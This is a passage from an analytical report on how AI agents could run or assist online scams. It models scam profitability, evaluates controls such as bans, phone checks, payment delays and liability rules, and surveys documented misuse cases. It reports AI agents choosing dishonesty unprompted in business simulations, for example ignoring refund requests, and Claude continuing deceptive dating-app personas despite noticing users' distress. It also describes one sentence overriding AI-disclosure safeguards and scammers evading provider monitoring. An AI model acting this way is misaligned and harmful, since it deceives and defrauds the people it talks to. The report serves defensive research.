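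Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, has additional safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic doesn't name fraud among these areas, so whether Fable refuses to play a dishonest seller probably depends on the model's own judgement. These results are for the September models. Anthropic has since released the 5.2 versions, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed their system card in November.

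### Misconduct that nobody requested

Refusal depends on a request that a model can recognise as harmful. In several recent experiments, agents received no such request but chose dishonest methods themselves while pursuing an ordinary business goal.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard worked with Andon Labs, a company that studies how agents run businesses, to test 20 commercial models in business simulations. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the agents had acted deliberately "to maximize profitability".

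In one of Andon's simulations, agents run competing vending businesses. Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring customers' emails about refunds would save money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so the dishonesty wasn't necessary for success.

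Keeping a customer's money after failing to provide what they paid for is close to what the furniture seller does. But the customers were simulated, and a model may behave differently if it thinks the exercise is a game. Avoiding refunds is also less extreme than inventing a product to collect the fee.

Instructions can make a model more likely to manipulate or deceive people even when they don't call for it. Axios reports that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when instructed to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of failure in leading models working as autonomous agents, including helping with fraud.

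A scammer could benefit from this without describing a scam. If an operator tells an agent to earn as much as it can from online sales and never checks the complaints, the agent might sell dishonestly even though its instructions contain nothing for it to refuse. An honest but careless business owner could get the same result by accident. Customers would lose the same $70 in either case, and an investigator who read the instructions might be unable to tell the two operators apart.

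## What would an agent-run scam cost, and what stands in its way?

A scammer who finds a model that will run the scam still has to make a profit, and the model is only one of the expenses. Platforms close the scammer's accounts, which cost money to replace. Banks reverse some payments, and the people who move the money take a cut. A short calculation shows how much each of these reduces the scammer's profit and which defences are likely to reduce it most.

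### A simple profit model

For a scam that consists of many short conversations, the expected profit per conversation is:

expected profit = (share who pay × amount × share kept) − AI cost − account cost

The "share kept" is what remains of the takings after reversed payments and helpers' cuts. The account cost is the price of an account divided by the number of conversations it survives. Setting the profit to zero gives the smallest share of targets who must pay for the scam to cover its costs:

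break-even share = (AI cost + account cost) ÷ (amount × share kept)

In Squire's simulated furniture sales, the 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in model use, or about 1.5 cents each, and the delivery fee was $70. A scammer who had no other costs and kept the whole fee would break even if about one in 4,600 buyers (0.02%) paid. The break-even rate would be slightly lower still, because the $18.12 also covered the simulated buyers.

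The table adds other costs one at a time. The $5 account, its lifetime and the 40% loss are illustrative assumptions. Schulz and colleagues measured the cost of the screen task when an agent fetched one medical report from a website.

| Costs included | Cost per conversation | Kept from each $70 | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | $0.015 | $70 | 0.02% |
| Plus a $5 account that lasts 20 conversations | $0.265 | $70 | 0.38% |
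| Plus a loss of 40% of the takings | $0.265 | $42 | 0.63% |
| Plus one screen task per conversation, at $0.187 | $0.452 | $42 | 1.08% |
| The same, but the account lasts five conversations | $1.202 | $42 | 2.86% |

Adding the cost of one cheap account raises the break-even share more than 17-fold. If the buyer pays only half the fee in advance, every figure in the last column doubles.

We don't know whether real buyers would pay often enough. Squire's buyers were AI models, and nobody seems to have published a rate for real people. But people who answer a listing for free furniture already want it, so the required 1% doesn't look very hard to reach.

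The model leaves out the cost of setting up the scam, which may be small. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200. The model also leaves out the risk of punishment. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators of romance-baiting scams, so this risk probably adds little to the expected cost of a conversation.

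### Why operating a screen costs more than chatting

Squire's sellers usually got paid after about three short replies, whereas an agent that operates a computer has to process a new screenshot before every action or small batch of actions.

Providers charge for the tokens in those screenshots as well as in the text. Suppose the seller's instructions and the chat so far come to about 1,000 tokens. To write three replies, the model reads about 3,000 tokens. If an agent takes 30 actions to open an account and looks at its three latest screenshots before each one, at 1,500 tokens per screenshot, it reads 135,000 tokens, or 45 times as many. Batching actions would narrow the difference in cost, as would the discounts some providers give for repeated input.

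Measured costs differ in the same direction. Fetching a medical report, at $0.187, cost about 12 times as much as one of Squire's conversations. At the high end, Simular Sai's runs on the long tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* cost $15.70 each. If a scammer needed a run like that for every buyer and kept $42 of each fee, more than 37% of buyers would have to pay for the scam to break even. These tests used different models and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the difference.

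A scammer can reduce the cost by having the agent use the screen less often. The agent has to register an account only once and can use it for every conversation until it is shut down. It can also check the payment app once for 20 buyers, which would cut the cost of checking from $0.187 to less than a cent per buyer. But a buyer who has just paid and wants an answer may not wait for the next check.

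### The workers an agent would replace

Squire's figures suggest that AI conversation is almost free, but insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for model use. The length of the conversations may partly explain the difference. A romance-baiting chat lasts for weeks, and the model has to process some of the history again before each reply, which adds to the cost. The insiders were also describing prices in 2024 and 2025.

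For short chats, a model is probably cheaper than even a badly paid worker. A former caller for a Ukrainian fraud operation said he earned about $500 a month plus roughly 8% of the takings, according to UNN's *From a $500 base salary to a percentage of the "closure"*. If he worked 176 hours a month and spent five minutes on each conversation, his base pay would be about 24 cents per conversation, 16 times Squire's figure. His commission on a $70 fee would add $5.60. This is one man's account, and the hours and minutes are assumptions, but even large errors in them would not close the gap.

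Trafficked workers may cost much less than he did. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, interviewed 19 survivors of scam centres in 2025, and none had received the full salary they were promised. In OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), survivors describe working more than 16 hours a day and building up "debts" for missing their targets. Some had to pay to leave. One paid over $3,000, and traffickers demanded $30,000 to release another. So the centres also make money from their workers, which they couldn't do with agents.

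But coercion also costs money. Survivors described guarded compounds the size of small towns, and some saw managers paying police officers. An operation that relied on agents would need fewer guards and dormitories. So far, however, raids don't seem to have made labour scarce. OHCHR reports that centres often reopen or move after a raid and quickly replace the people who were released.

The cost of labour may matter less to a centre than how much each worker brings in. One Bangladeshi survivor had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to make $200,000 in profit, or about $133,000 a year. OHCHR cites an estimate of $43.8 billion a year for the Mekong region and a workforce of at least 300,000, which gives a similar figure of about $146,000 per worker. That calculation is rough because the workforce estimate isn't limited to the Mekong. It is also unclear whether such totals are profits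 or revenues. OHCHR describes a separate global estimate of $64 billion as profits, while UN News (2026) calls it revenues.

If a worker really brings in $133,000 a year, an agent that raised this by 5% would earn the centre an extra $6,650, which is more than the Ukrainian caller's basic pay for a year. An agent that brought in 5% less would leave the centre worse off even if it cost nothing. A centre's decision to use agents may therefore depend more on how well they persuade people than on what they cost.

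### Why costly conversation made scammers selective

The cost of conversation also affects whom scammers target. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) considers emails that offer the reader a share of hidden millions. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and 34% mentioned another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with such scams, so a scammer who can invent stolen millions would seem to have good reason to invent a different country too.

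Herley argues that scammers send absurd emails because sending them costs almost nothing, while answering the replies takes hours. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are also the most likely to pay, so the scammer spends less time on the many people who would answer a believable email but become suspicious later.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of a conversation. Talking to everyone is profitable only if

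*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, the gain from each person who pays has to be at least 99 times the cost of a conversation. This is the same condition as the break-even formula above, because *G* + *C* is the money the scammer keeps from a successful conversation.

When talking to everyone would be unprofitable, the scammer has to guess who is worth pursuing. Herley gives the example of a scammer who can tell a likely payer from an unlikely one 90% of the time and gains nine times as much from a successful conversation as a failed one costs. If 10% of the population would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing about 82% of those people. If only 1% would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing 34% of them. Potential victims fall 10-fold, but actual victims fall almost 24-fold because the scammer also has to be more selective.

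Cheap conversation removes much of this protection. In Herley's example, pursuing one person costs $20. If each victim brings in $2,000, the scammer needs 1% of targets to pay to break even. At 1.5 cents per conversation, the scammer would need only one in about 133,000. The scammer could then open with a believable story and keep talking to people who have doubts. This would expose people whom the absurd stories used to put off, and it would waste the time of many others who would never pay.

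A lower cost per conversation would also make small groups of victims worth pursuing. In one of Herley's examples, dividing the same potential victims among 20 separate kinds of scam reduces the number of actual victims 17-fold, because each scam has fewer likely payers to find. In the formula, a 20-fold fall in the cost of a conversation would almost exactly cancel that reduction. This strengthens a scammer's case for using agents on small classifieds sites, which each have only a few possible buyers.

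Scammers would still have reasons to be selective. If a suspicious buyer reports the listing and the platform closes a $5 account, the scammer loses as much money as about 330 conversations cost. In romance-baiting, a doubtful target can also waste the time of the senior specialist who takes over at the end. An agent might therefore talk to almost anyone at first but drop people who seem likely to report it or to back out late.

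Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails is plausible but untested. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may copy a familiar format because they can't afford anything better, and a few less obvious emails may make most of the money. This is a good objection, but it concerns why scammers write as they do, and the break-even condition holds whether or not Herley is right about that.

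Herley also suggested flooding scammers with false targets, as "scam-baiters" do when they waste a scammer's time for fun. An hour of pointless chat uses up a human worker's time, but if a model does the chatting, it costs the scammer perhaps a few cents. A decoy could still help by getting the seller's payment details and passing them to the bank.

### The shortage of money mules

A thief gains little from money that a bank can take back. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that money mules, rather than stolen passwords, were therefore the scarce input in bank fraud.

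In their example, a thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who believes that passing on payments is a real job. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief by a money-transfer service that can't reverse the payment. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule has then lost the $8,100 that the thief gained.

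Each theft therefore requires a mule, a person who receives the stolen money, either for pay or because they were deceived. Recruiting mules is harder than stealing passwords. Torpig, a single network of infected computers, was stealing bank logins at a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled only one transfer. At one transfer per mule, the thieves behind Torpig would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use every login.

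The prices of stolen logins fit the same explanation. Sellers asked for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts. If emptying an account were easy, they would have done it themselves instead of giving up the other 95%. But these were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley point out that nobody had documented an actual sale. They also quote an upper estimate from the technology company Cisco that stolen logins might outnumber available mules by 10,000 to one.

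*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports that Krebs disputed part of the argument, replying that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which had to bear such losses themselves. This is an important correction to the claim that mules lose the money, but it doesn't affect the claim that mules are scarce.

In a scam, unlike in password theft, the victim sends the money. The buyer in the furniture scam approves the $70 payment, so the bank has less reason to reverse it and the scammer has less need for a mule to make it irreversible. The scammer still needs an account in someone else's name to stay anonymous. An agent can hold more conversations at almost no cost, but each successful scam increases the demand for these accounts.

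Scams that take small payments also collect less money from each account. Suppose a bank freezes an account after five payments. The account would have received $45,000 from transfers of $9,000, but only $350 from delivery fees. If the account cost $100 and a helper took 10%, the scammer would keep $215 of the $350, or about 61%. The 40% loss in the profit model is therefore reasonable for a small scam. In romance-baiting, where one victim may lose tens of thousands of dollars, the price of an account hardly matters.

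The supply of accounts may have grown since 2011. KELA, a company that monitors criminal forums, found advertisements for verified bank accounts, payment wallets, cryptocurrency-exchange accounts and complete laundering services. Some sellers used forged documents and deepfakes to pass identity checks, which reduces the need for a willing person. Like the prices of stolen logins, these advertisements show what sellers offer, not how much they deliver.

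Transactions on criminal marketplaces are better evidence. Tudou Guarantee, a marketplace that served scammers and launderers, handled $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026, according to RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. It had taken in merchants from Huione Guarantee, a similar marketplace, when Huione announced its closure. Scam centres also have their own supply of bank accounts. Some of the survivors in OHCHR's report had to open accounts for the criminals or hand over existing ones. One Thai survivor faced criminal charges over her accounts even after her rescue.

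None of these sources gives the number of usable accounts per potential victim. The bottleneck Florêncio and Herley described has probably eased, but it remains one of the few parts of a scam that cheaper conversation does not make easier.

### What a fake account costs

Accounts on social media and marketplaces are much easier to price. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to receive the text-message code that a platform sends each new user. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The figures below, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, are averages for the year to July 2025.

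| Country of the number | Price of one code | Platform | Price of one code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called these costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). An account that cost 10 cents and lasted 20 conversations would add half a cent to the cost of each one, a third of what Squire paid for the chat.

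But a phone code buys only a new, empty account, which may not last long or look convincing. Better accounts cost more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists Google advertising accounts with "high trust" at prices from £5 to €300. Workers in scam centres often set up dating and social media profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100, according to Gressel and colleagues. If the furniture seller needed a $100 identity for every 20 conversations, accounts would cost $5 per conversation and about 12% of buyers would have to pay. Romance-baiting scams can cover that cost because a single victim pays so much.

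### Where a control has the most effect

Controls can make each input to the profit model worse for the scammer. In the table's starting case, an account costs $5 and lasts 20 conversations, the scammer keeps 60% of the takings, and the break-even share is 0.63%. The table then makes each input ten times worse.

| Change | New break-even share |
|---|---|
| The AI costs ten times as much | 0.95% |
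| Accounts cost ten times as much, or last two conversations instead of 20 | 5.99% |
| The scammer keeps 6% of the takings instead of 60% | 6.31% |
| Accounts last two conversations and the scammer keeps 6% | 59.9% |

Raising the price of the AI has little effect because it was such a small part of the cost. Closing accounts sooner and recovering more of the money each have a much larger effect, and their effects multiply. This calculation applies to small, short scams. Romance-baiting can remain profitable with far worse odds on each input because the sums are larger.

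### Bans and monitoring by AI providers

Companies that host models can search for signs of fraud and close the accounts responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported doing so. Their reports show that they can find some scammers, but not how long a banned group stays away or how much business it loses.

Scam centres' use of ChatGPT is hard for the provider to detect. Of the 34 insiders who told Gressel and colleagues about its daily use, 30 said that workers reached it through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. The workers' copying and pasting is also hard to tell apart from ordinary translation. An agent that opened accounts and ran dozens of similar chats would leave a clearer pattern.

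Some safeguards within the models are also weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were supposed to disclose that they were AI, but Gressel and colleagues overrode this with one sentence in the instructions. They reported the problem to the major vendors. They tested older models, so current ones may behave differently.

A ban does not necessarily make the scam more expensive. In Squire's study, the model cost per payment was about 13 cents for Claude Opus and less than half a cent for DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Nemotron. A scammer who lost access to Opus and switched to DeepSeek would pay less and meet fewer objections. Switching would still take some time, and a novice who relied on a ready-made agent might give up.

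Bans and monitoring don't affect a scammer who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, but many people use such models through hosting companies. Squire accessed all ten models through one service, OpenRouter, which passed the requests to various hosts. Those companies could also look for fraud, although a skilled group could then move to its own hardware.

Monitoring also affects honest users. To recognise romance-baiting, a provider would probably have to examine several weeks of conversations, including many private ones. It might also suspend a real seller whose agent sends the same delivery terms to 40 buyers. Asking the user to confirm each payment or message is less intrusive, but it reduces the time the agent saves.

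### Phone and identity checks

The Cambridge prices are the best available evidence that phone checks can raise the cost of fake accounts. A code for a Japanese number costs about 49 times as much as one for a British number. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. The countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rules caused the whole difference.

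Platforms can also make some phone numbers less useful to scammers. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference arose because many platforms have learned to block virtual numbers, while numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers. If a scammer paid the average US price for every attempt, a 21% success rate would raise the cost of a verified account from $0.26 to about $1.24.

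National rules are easy to avoid when a platform accepts numbers from anywhere. A fake Facebook account with a Russian number can post in an American group without most people noticing. WhatsApp and Telegram, however, show the number to other users, which makes a local number more valuable and helps explain why verifications for those apps have higher prices. Russia banned third-party registrations, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of verifications with Russian numbers, though vendors in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, but the Cambridge researchers did not yet have results on its effects.

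Even if phone checks raised prices worldwide to the Japanese level, the effect would be limited. That price is almost the same as the $5 per account assumed in the profit model, where fewer than 1% of buyers need to pay for the scam to be profitable. Phone checks are therefore more useful when combined with quick bans, which make the scammer pay for new accounts more often.

These checks work the same way whichever model the scammer uses, including open-weight models. They burden people who have no accepted identity document or don't want to link one to every account. Honest users of agents would have to take over whenever a site required a code or a face scan, though perhaps only once for each account.

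### Recognising agents on websites

A website can look for signs that software is operating the browser, such as the timing of clicks, or it can ask agents to identify themselves. To identify an agent, its provider signs the agent's requests cryptographically, and the website checks the signature against a key the provider has published. A valid signature shows which provider the agent came from. It doesn't show whether the agent's user is honest, but the website can report abuse to the provider, which knows which account was used.

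Websites can currently learn little from a missing signature, because hardly any of the legitimate agents that Arkose Labs observed provided a verified identity. A site that blocked all unsigned agents would therefore turn away nearly all legitimate ones. Signatures would become more informative if most legitimate agents used them.

Detection without signatures can flag more legitimate agents than fraudulent ones. Suppose 1% of the agents on a site are run by fraudsters, and a detector flags 95% of those but also 5% of the legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 agents, it would flag 95 fraudulent and 495 legitimate ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. The site could require an extra check for flagged agents, but banning them all would drive away customers. No public test seems to show how well such detectors separate fraudulent agents from legitimate ones.

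A fraudster with an open-weight model can leave out the signature and try to pass the agent off as a person, so signed identification can't catch such an agent directly. A site could give unsigned visitors fewer privileges, but if many sites did this, they might also shut out people who run their own agents, such as OpenClaw users, and favour customers of a few large companies.

Limiting behaviour may be fairer than trying to recognise agents. A marketplace could restrict how many buyers a new seller can message in a day, or hold the delivery fee until the buyer confirms that the furniture has arrived. Holding the fee would remove the profit from the furniture scam whether a person or an agent ran it, as long as the buyer paid through the marketplace, but honest sellers would wait longer for their money.

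### Payment delays, recipient checks and liability

Banks can recover a large share of stolen money if they act in time. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from businesses and a charity that Krebs reported in 2010 and 2011. Thieves took about $5.0 million in total, and the banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million (79%). If banks recovered the same share of furniture fees, the scammer would keep 21%, and the break-even share would rise from 0.63% to about 1.8%.

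That figure may be too optimistic for scams. The five cases involved transfers that the victims hadn't approved, and a journalist chose which ones to report. A buyer who approved a payment may not complain until days later, when the furniture fails to arrive. Instant payment systems give banks even less time to act. KELA links Brazil's growing role in the money-mule trade to the rapid adoption of PIX, the country's instant payment system.

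A delay gives the customer time to reconsider and the bank time to examine the receiving account. It suits a first transfer of $20,000 to a new investment company much better than a $70 payment, since banks could hardly hold every small payment for review. A recipient check compares the name the customer enters with the name on the account. It helps most when the scammer impersonates someone specific, such as the victim's bank. The furniture buyer doesn't know the seller's real name, so a match offers little protection.

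How hard banks try to prevent fraud depends partly on who pays for it. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, in many cases to $50, and banks often refund the full loss. Florêncio and Herley argue that this forces banks to make transfers either reversible or hard for the customer to deny. Otherwise, a dishonest customer could send money to a second account, claim that a thief had done it and collect a refund. Krebs observed that losses fell mainly on businesses, which Regulation E doesn't protect. This is consistent with the argument, though businesses also tend to have more money to steal.

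Regulation E offers little help to the furniture buyer, who made the payment willingly. Britain went further in October 2024 by requiring payment firms to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for mule accounts among its own customers. But firms may deduct up to £100 from a claim, so a victim who lost the equivalent of $70 might get nothing back. Reimbursement also reduces the scammer's takings only if it leads firms to stop more payments.

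Lawmakers could make platforms bear part of the loss in the same way. A marketplace that had to refund delivery fees would have a strong reason to close a fraudulent seller's account after two conversations instead of 20, one of the changes with the largest effect in the profit model. It would also have reason to demand identity documents from every seller and block agents it couldn't identify.

Payment controls and liability rules apply whether the scammer uses a hosted model, an open-weight model or human workers. Honest users of agents would have more payments held and would be asked more often to confirm purchases in person. A bank can ask the account holder whether they meant to send the money, but if the customer's own agent chose the recipient, the answer is less clear, and so is who should bear the loss.

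## What misuse has been documented?

Most public evidence of AI in scams comes from the companies whose models the scammers used. It includes many cases of drafting, several of building, a few of conversing on a large scale, and very little operating. No public case shows an agent doing every step of a scam.

These companies know about losses mainly from what the scammers typed. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, presents the most notable and novel activity of the previous eight months. The published cases are good evidence of what criminals have tried, but they don't show how common each practice is.

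### Translating and drafting

A task scam offers people money for trivial work, then makes them deposit their own money before they can withdraw earnings that don't exist. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes one that probably originated in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write job offers in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. Few scam centres could find staff who write all six languages, so even using AI just to draft messages can greatly increase the number of people they reach.

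By October 2025, OpenAI had banned further networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It concluded that most of the scam activity fitted AI into "existing scam playbooks" instead of creating new kinds of scam. All the operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and reach more people, and most of their requests were for simple help such as translation.

One of the more elaborate schemes began with mass text messages to American phone numbers, one of which reached an OpenAI investigator. The texts invited people to join a WhatsApp group, where about half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One account played the expert, and the others played investors with varying confidence and experience. People had scripted the conversation in advance, and the scammers had translated it from Chinese in a single block, though a target could easily have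 mistaken it for a live discussion or for several chatbots. The evidence is unusually complete because OpenAI could compare the requests to ChatGPT with the messages its investigator received.

OpenAI's Stubbs similarly said in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that scammers most often misuse the company's models to translate victims' messages and get help with the next reply. OpenAI can observe only its own models, so it would miss a group that had automated its chats with an open-weight model. But people who worked in the compounds also describe using AI to draft messages. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a former forced labourer named Okindo said that many workers in his compound used the free version of ChatGPT to write messages about bogus cryptocurrency investments. Reuters couldn't verify his full account,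 but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was one of several Kenyans freed from compounds that year, and his story broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers.

People also use ChatGPT to identify scams, and OpenAI estimates that they have done so up to three times as often as scammers have used it to run them. This is the company's own estimate of usage, and it doesn't measure how many people avoided losing money.

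Drafting was still common in 2026. In February, OpenAI described an advance-fee scam it named "False Witness", which targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers, very probably in Cambodia, posed as at least six fictitious law firms and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They offered to recover the lost money but demanded payments first, including a 15% "service fee". They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make fake bar association cards. Forged documents don't exactly fit any of the four kinds of AI involvement, but they are closest to drafting because people send them to the victim.

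The scammers' own messages suggest that individual victims of False Witness lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. The FBI and at least one law firm the scammers impersonated had published warnings about the scam, which are independent evidence that it was real. We can't tell from the warnings how much the AI contributed.

The network near Poipet, which OpenAI described in July 2026 after a first lead from WhatsApp, ran several kinds of scam at once. Some members used dating profiles to build trust and then proposed investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake gambling bonuses or posed as police and demanded fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT for their conversations and images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. The network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Its members mentioned individual losses of thousands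 of dollars, but the total is unknown.

Members of the network also used ChatGPT to make adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that offered flights, meals and visas. The adverts suggest that ChatGPT was helping the workers there rather than replacing them, because an operation that had handed its conversations over to AI would have little reason to recruit chatters. They don't show how many chats each worker handled.

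### Chatbots that talk to targets

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot that sold romance scammers help with writing messages. A scammer could, for example, ask it to write a compliment for a potential victim. The bot gave access to several AI models, and its operators advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" (emotionally intelligent). It had more than 10,000 monthly users, who were its customers, not scam victims. Anthropic published no figure for losses.

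The dating scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait" put a model in direct contact with the Indonesian men it targeted. The network very probably worked from Cambodia and used OpenAI's API and ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

The scam started with social media ads for a fictitious dating and escort service, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads linked to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram with a promo code. There, staff using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the conversation as the receptionist. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these messages a person read before they were sent.

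The men were then invited to join a fake dating platform, where a "mentor" took over. The mentors used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to complete paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card, supporting a woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit. In the final stage, which the scammers called the "kill", they invented one larger fee. In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a made-up data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it is closer to $1,200 at recent exchange rates.

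The operation used AI for conversing, drafting and building. The chatbot talked with the men, the mentors used AI to draft, and other staff used ChatGPT to help connect the API and update the fake dating site. Automation was heaviest at the start, when there were many men and each conversation was worth little. People handled the later stages, where a mistake could lose a large payment. This fits the division of labour that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues.

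OpenAI says the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". It bases this on what the scammers entered into the chatbot, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. The entries included daily reports that listed each target and the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final payment. Managers had some reason to want accurate reports, but workers under pressure to meet quotas had reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI couldn't check the figures. OpenAI also thought the targeted ads were a key reason why people engaged with the scam, so the takings can't all be attributed to the chatbot.

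The largest known case of AI holding a scam's conversations is a network of more than 20 fake dating apps, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. A China-based studio used Claude to build the apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of roughly 117 a minute, without a worker approving each one.

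The apps limited users to an allowance of messages and matches, which they could refill with coins bought in the app. The studio therefore earned more from longer conversations and didn't need a fake investment or a family emergency to get paid. Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's income or the users' losses.

Even this operation depended on people. About one profile in four belonged to a gig worker, who could make a live video call or follow the user on social media if the user doubted that the app was real. When no worker was available for a call, the app could show pre-recorded video instead. Claude conversed with some users, while the workers talked to others by tapping one of three replies that a smaller model from another company had drafted.

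Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the conversation mentioned neither the payments nor the claim that everyone was human. But in a few cases Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning and still continued, including when users revealed that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. Because these users were real, this is stronger evidence than Squire's simulated furniture sales that a model may deceive people even when it has noticed a problem.

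### Software made for scam centres

Scam centres can also get AI through specialised software. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they had used. He investigated them with the Associated Press for C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies security threats. C4ADS downloaded some of the tools and searched their code for connections to AI models.

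KT Smart Translation lets a worker use accounts on 14 social media and messaging platforms from one program. It translates messages between more than 100 languages through four services, including ChatGPT and Google Translate. Managers can have any chat translated into Chinese, so they can supervise workers whose language they don't speak. One of KT's four chatbots uses GPT-4 to draft replies for a character, but the worker still chooses what to send. The worker can also teach this chatbot about a particular profession, so that a person with little schooling can pose as, say, an engineer.

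The other set of tools came from the company 007TG. Its SCRM Champion program manages chats on 15 platforms and can suggest replies or send them automatically. Sending them automatically would count as conversing. C4ADS confirmed that the program connects to OpenAI's models but couldn't identify the exact ones because the code was encrypted. C4ADS didn't show that any scam centre let the program reply without a worker.

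Some of the other claims about SCRM Champion come from a 2024 advert for an engineer to build it. According to the advert, the program should let workers share lists of targets and check whether a colleague had already contacted someone. The advert shows what 007TG wanted, which isn't necessarily what the engineer delivered.

Another 007TG product, CloudSeven, monitors workers by recording their hours, taking random screenshots of their desktops and producing reports for managers. C4ADS found connections to more than 20 AI models and providers in CloudSeven's code, so a customer who lost access to one model could switch to another. But the monitoring ran in a separate file, and C4ADS couldn't tell which models that file used, if any.

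007TG also advertised CtrlFire, a tool that could operate many accounts on X automatically. Either a computer-use agent or a script could do this. C4ADS didn't analyse the tool's code, so CtrlFire isn't evidence that a model was choosing the actions.

The Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, worked with this kind of software. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026) identifies the compound as Tai Chang and the software as KT. Koorimannil posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each target fall in love with her. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks.

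Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so he can't have talked much with most of them. The case is good evidence that AI can help one worker reach people in many languages. It is also evidence that much of the work still needed a person, since the compound used violence to force people to do it.

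The evidence about money is better here than in most other cases because it doesn't depend on the scammers' own claims. TRM Labs traced blockchain payments at the Associated Press's request and found that scammers who had bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars. The AI Incident Database's *SCRM Champion* links 007TG to scam networks that took in $75 million. These figures are the customers' total takings, and nobody knows how much less they would have made without AI.

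007TG closed in December 2025. It announced that hackers had broken into its servers, but C4ADS couldn't establish the real reason. OpenAI banned three accounts after the Associated Press shared its findings.

### Card shops, false identities and stolen data

Criminals have also used AI to build services that they sell to other fraudsters. In one of the August 2025 cases, a Spanish-speaking criminal ran an invite-only website that tested and resold stolen credit cards. Anthropic found that the criminal used Claude Code to write software that spread the tests across three card-checking services. Once built, the software could test cards without a model directing each step, much like the scripts that fraudsters used before.

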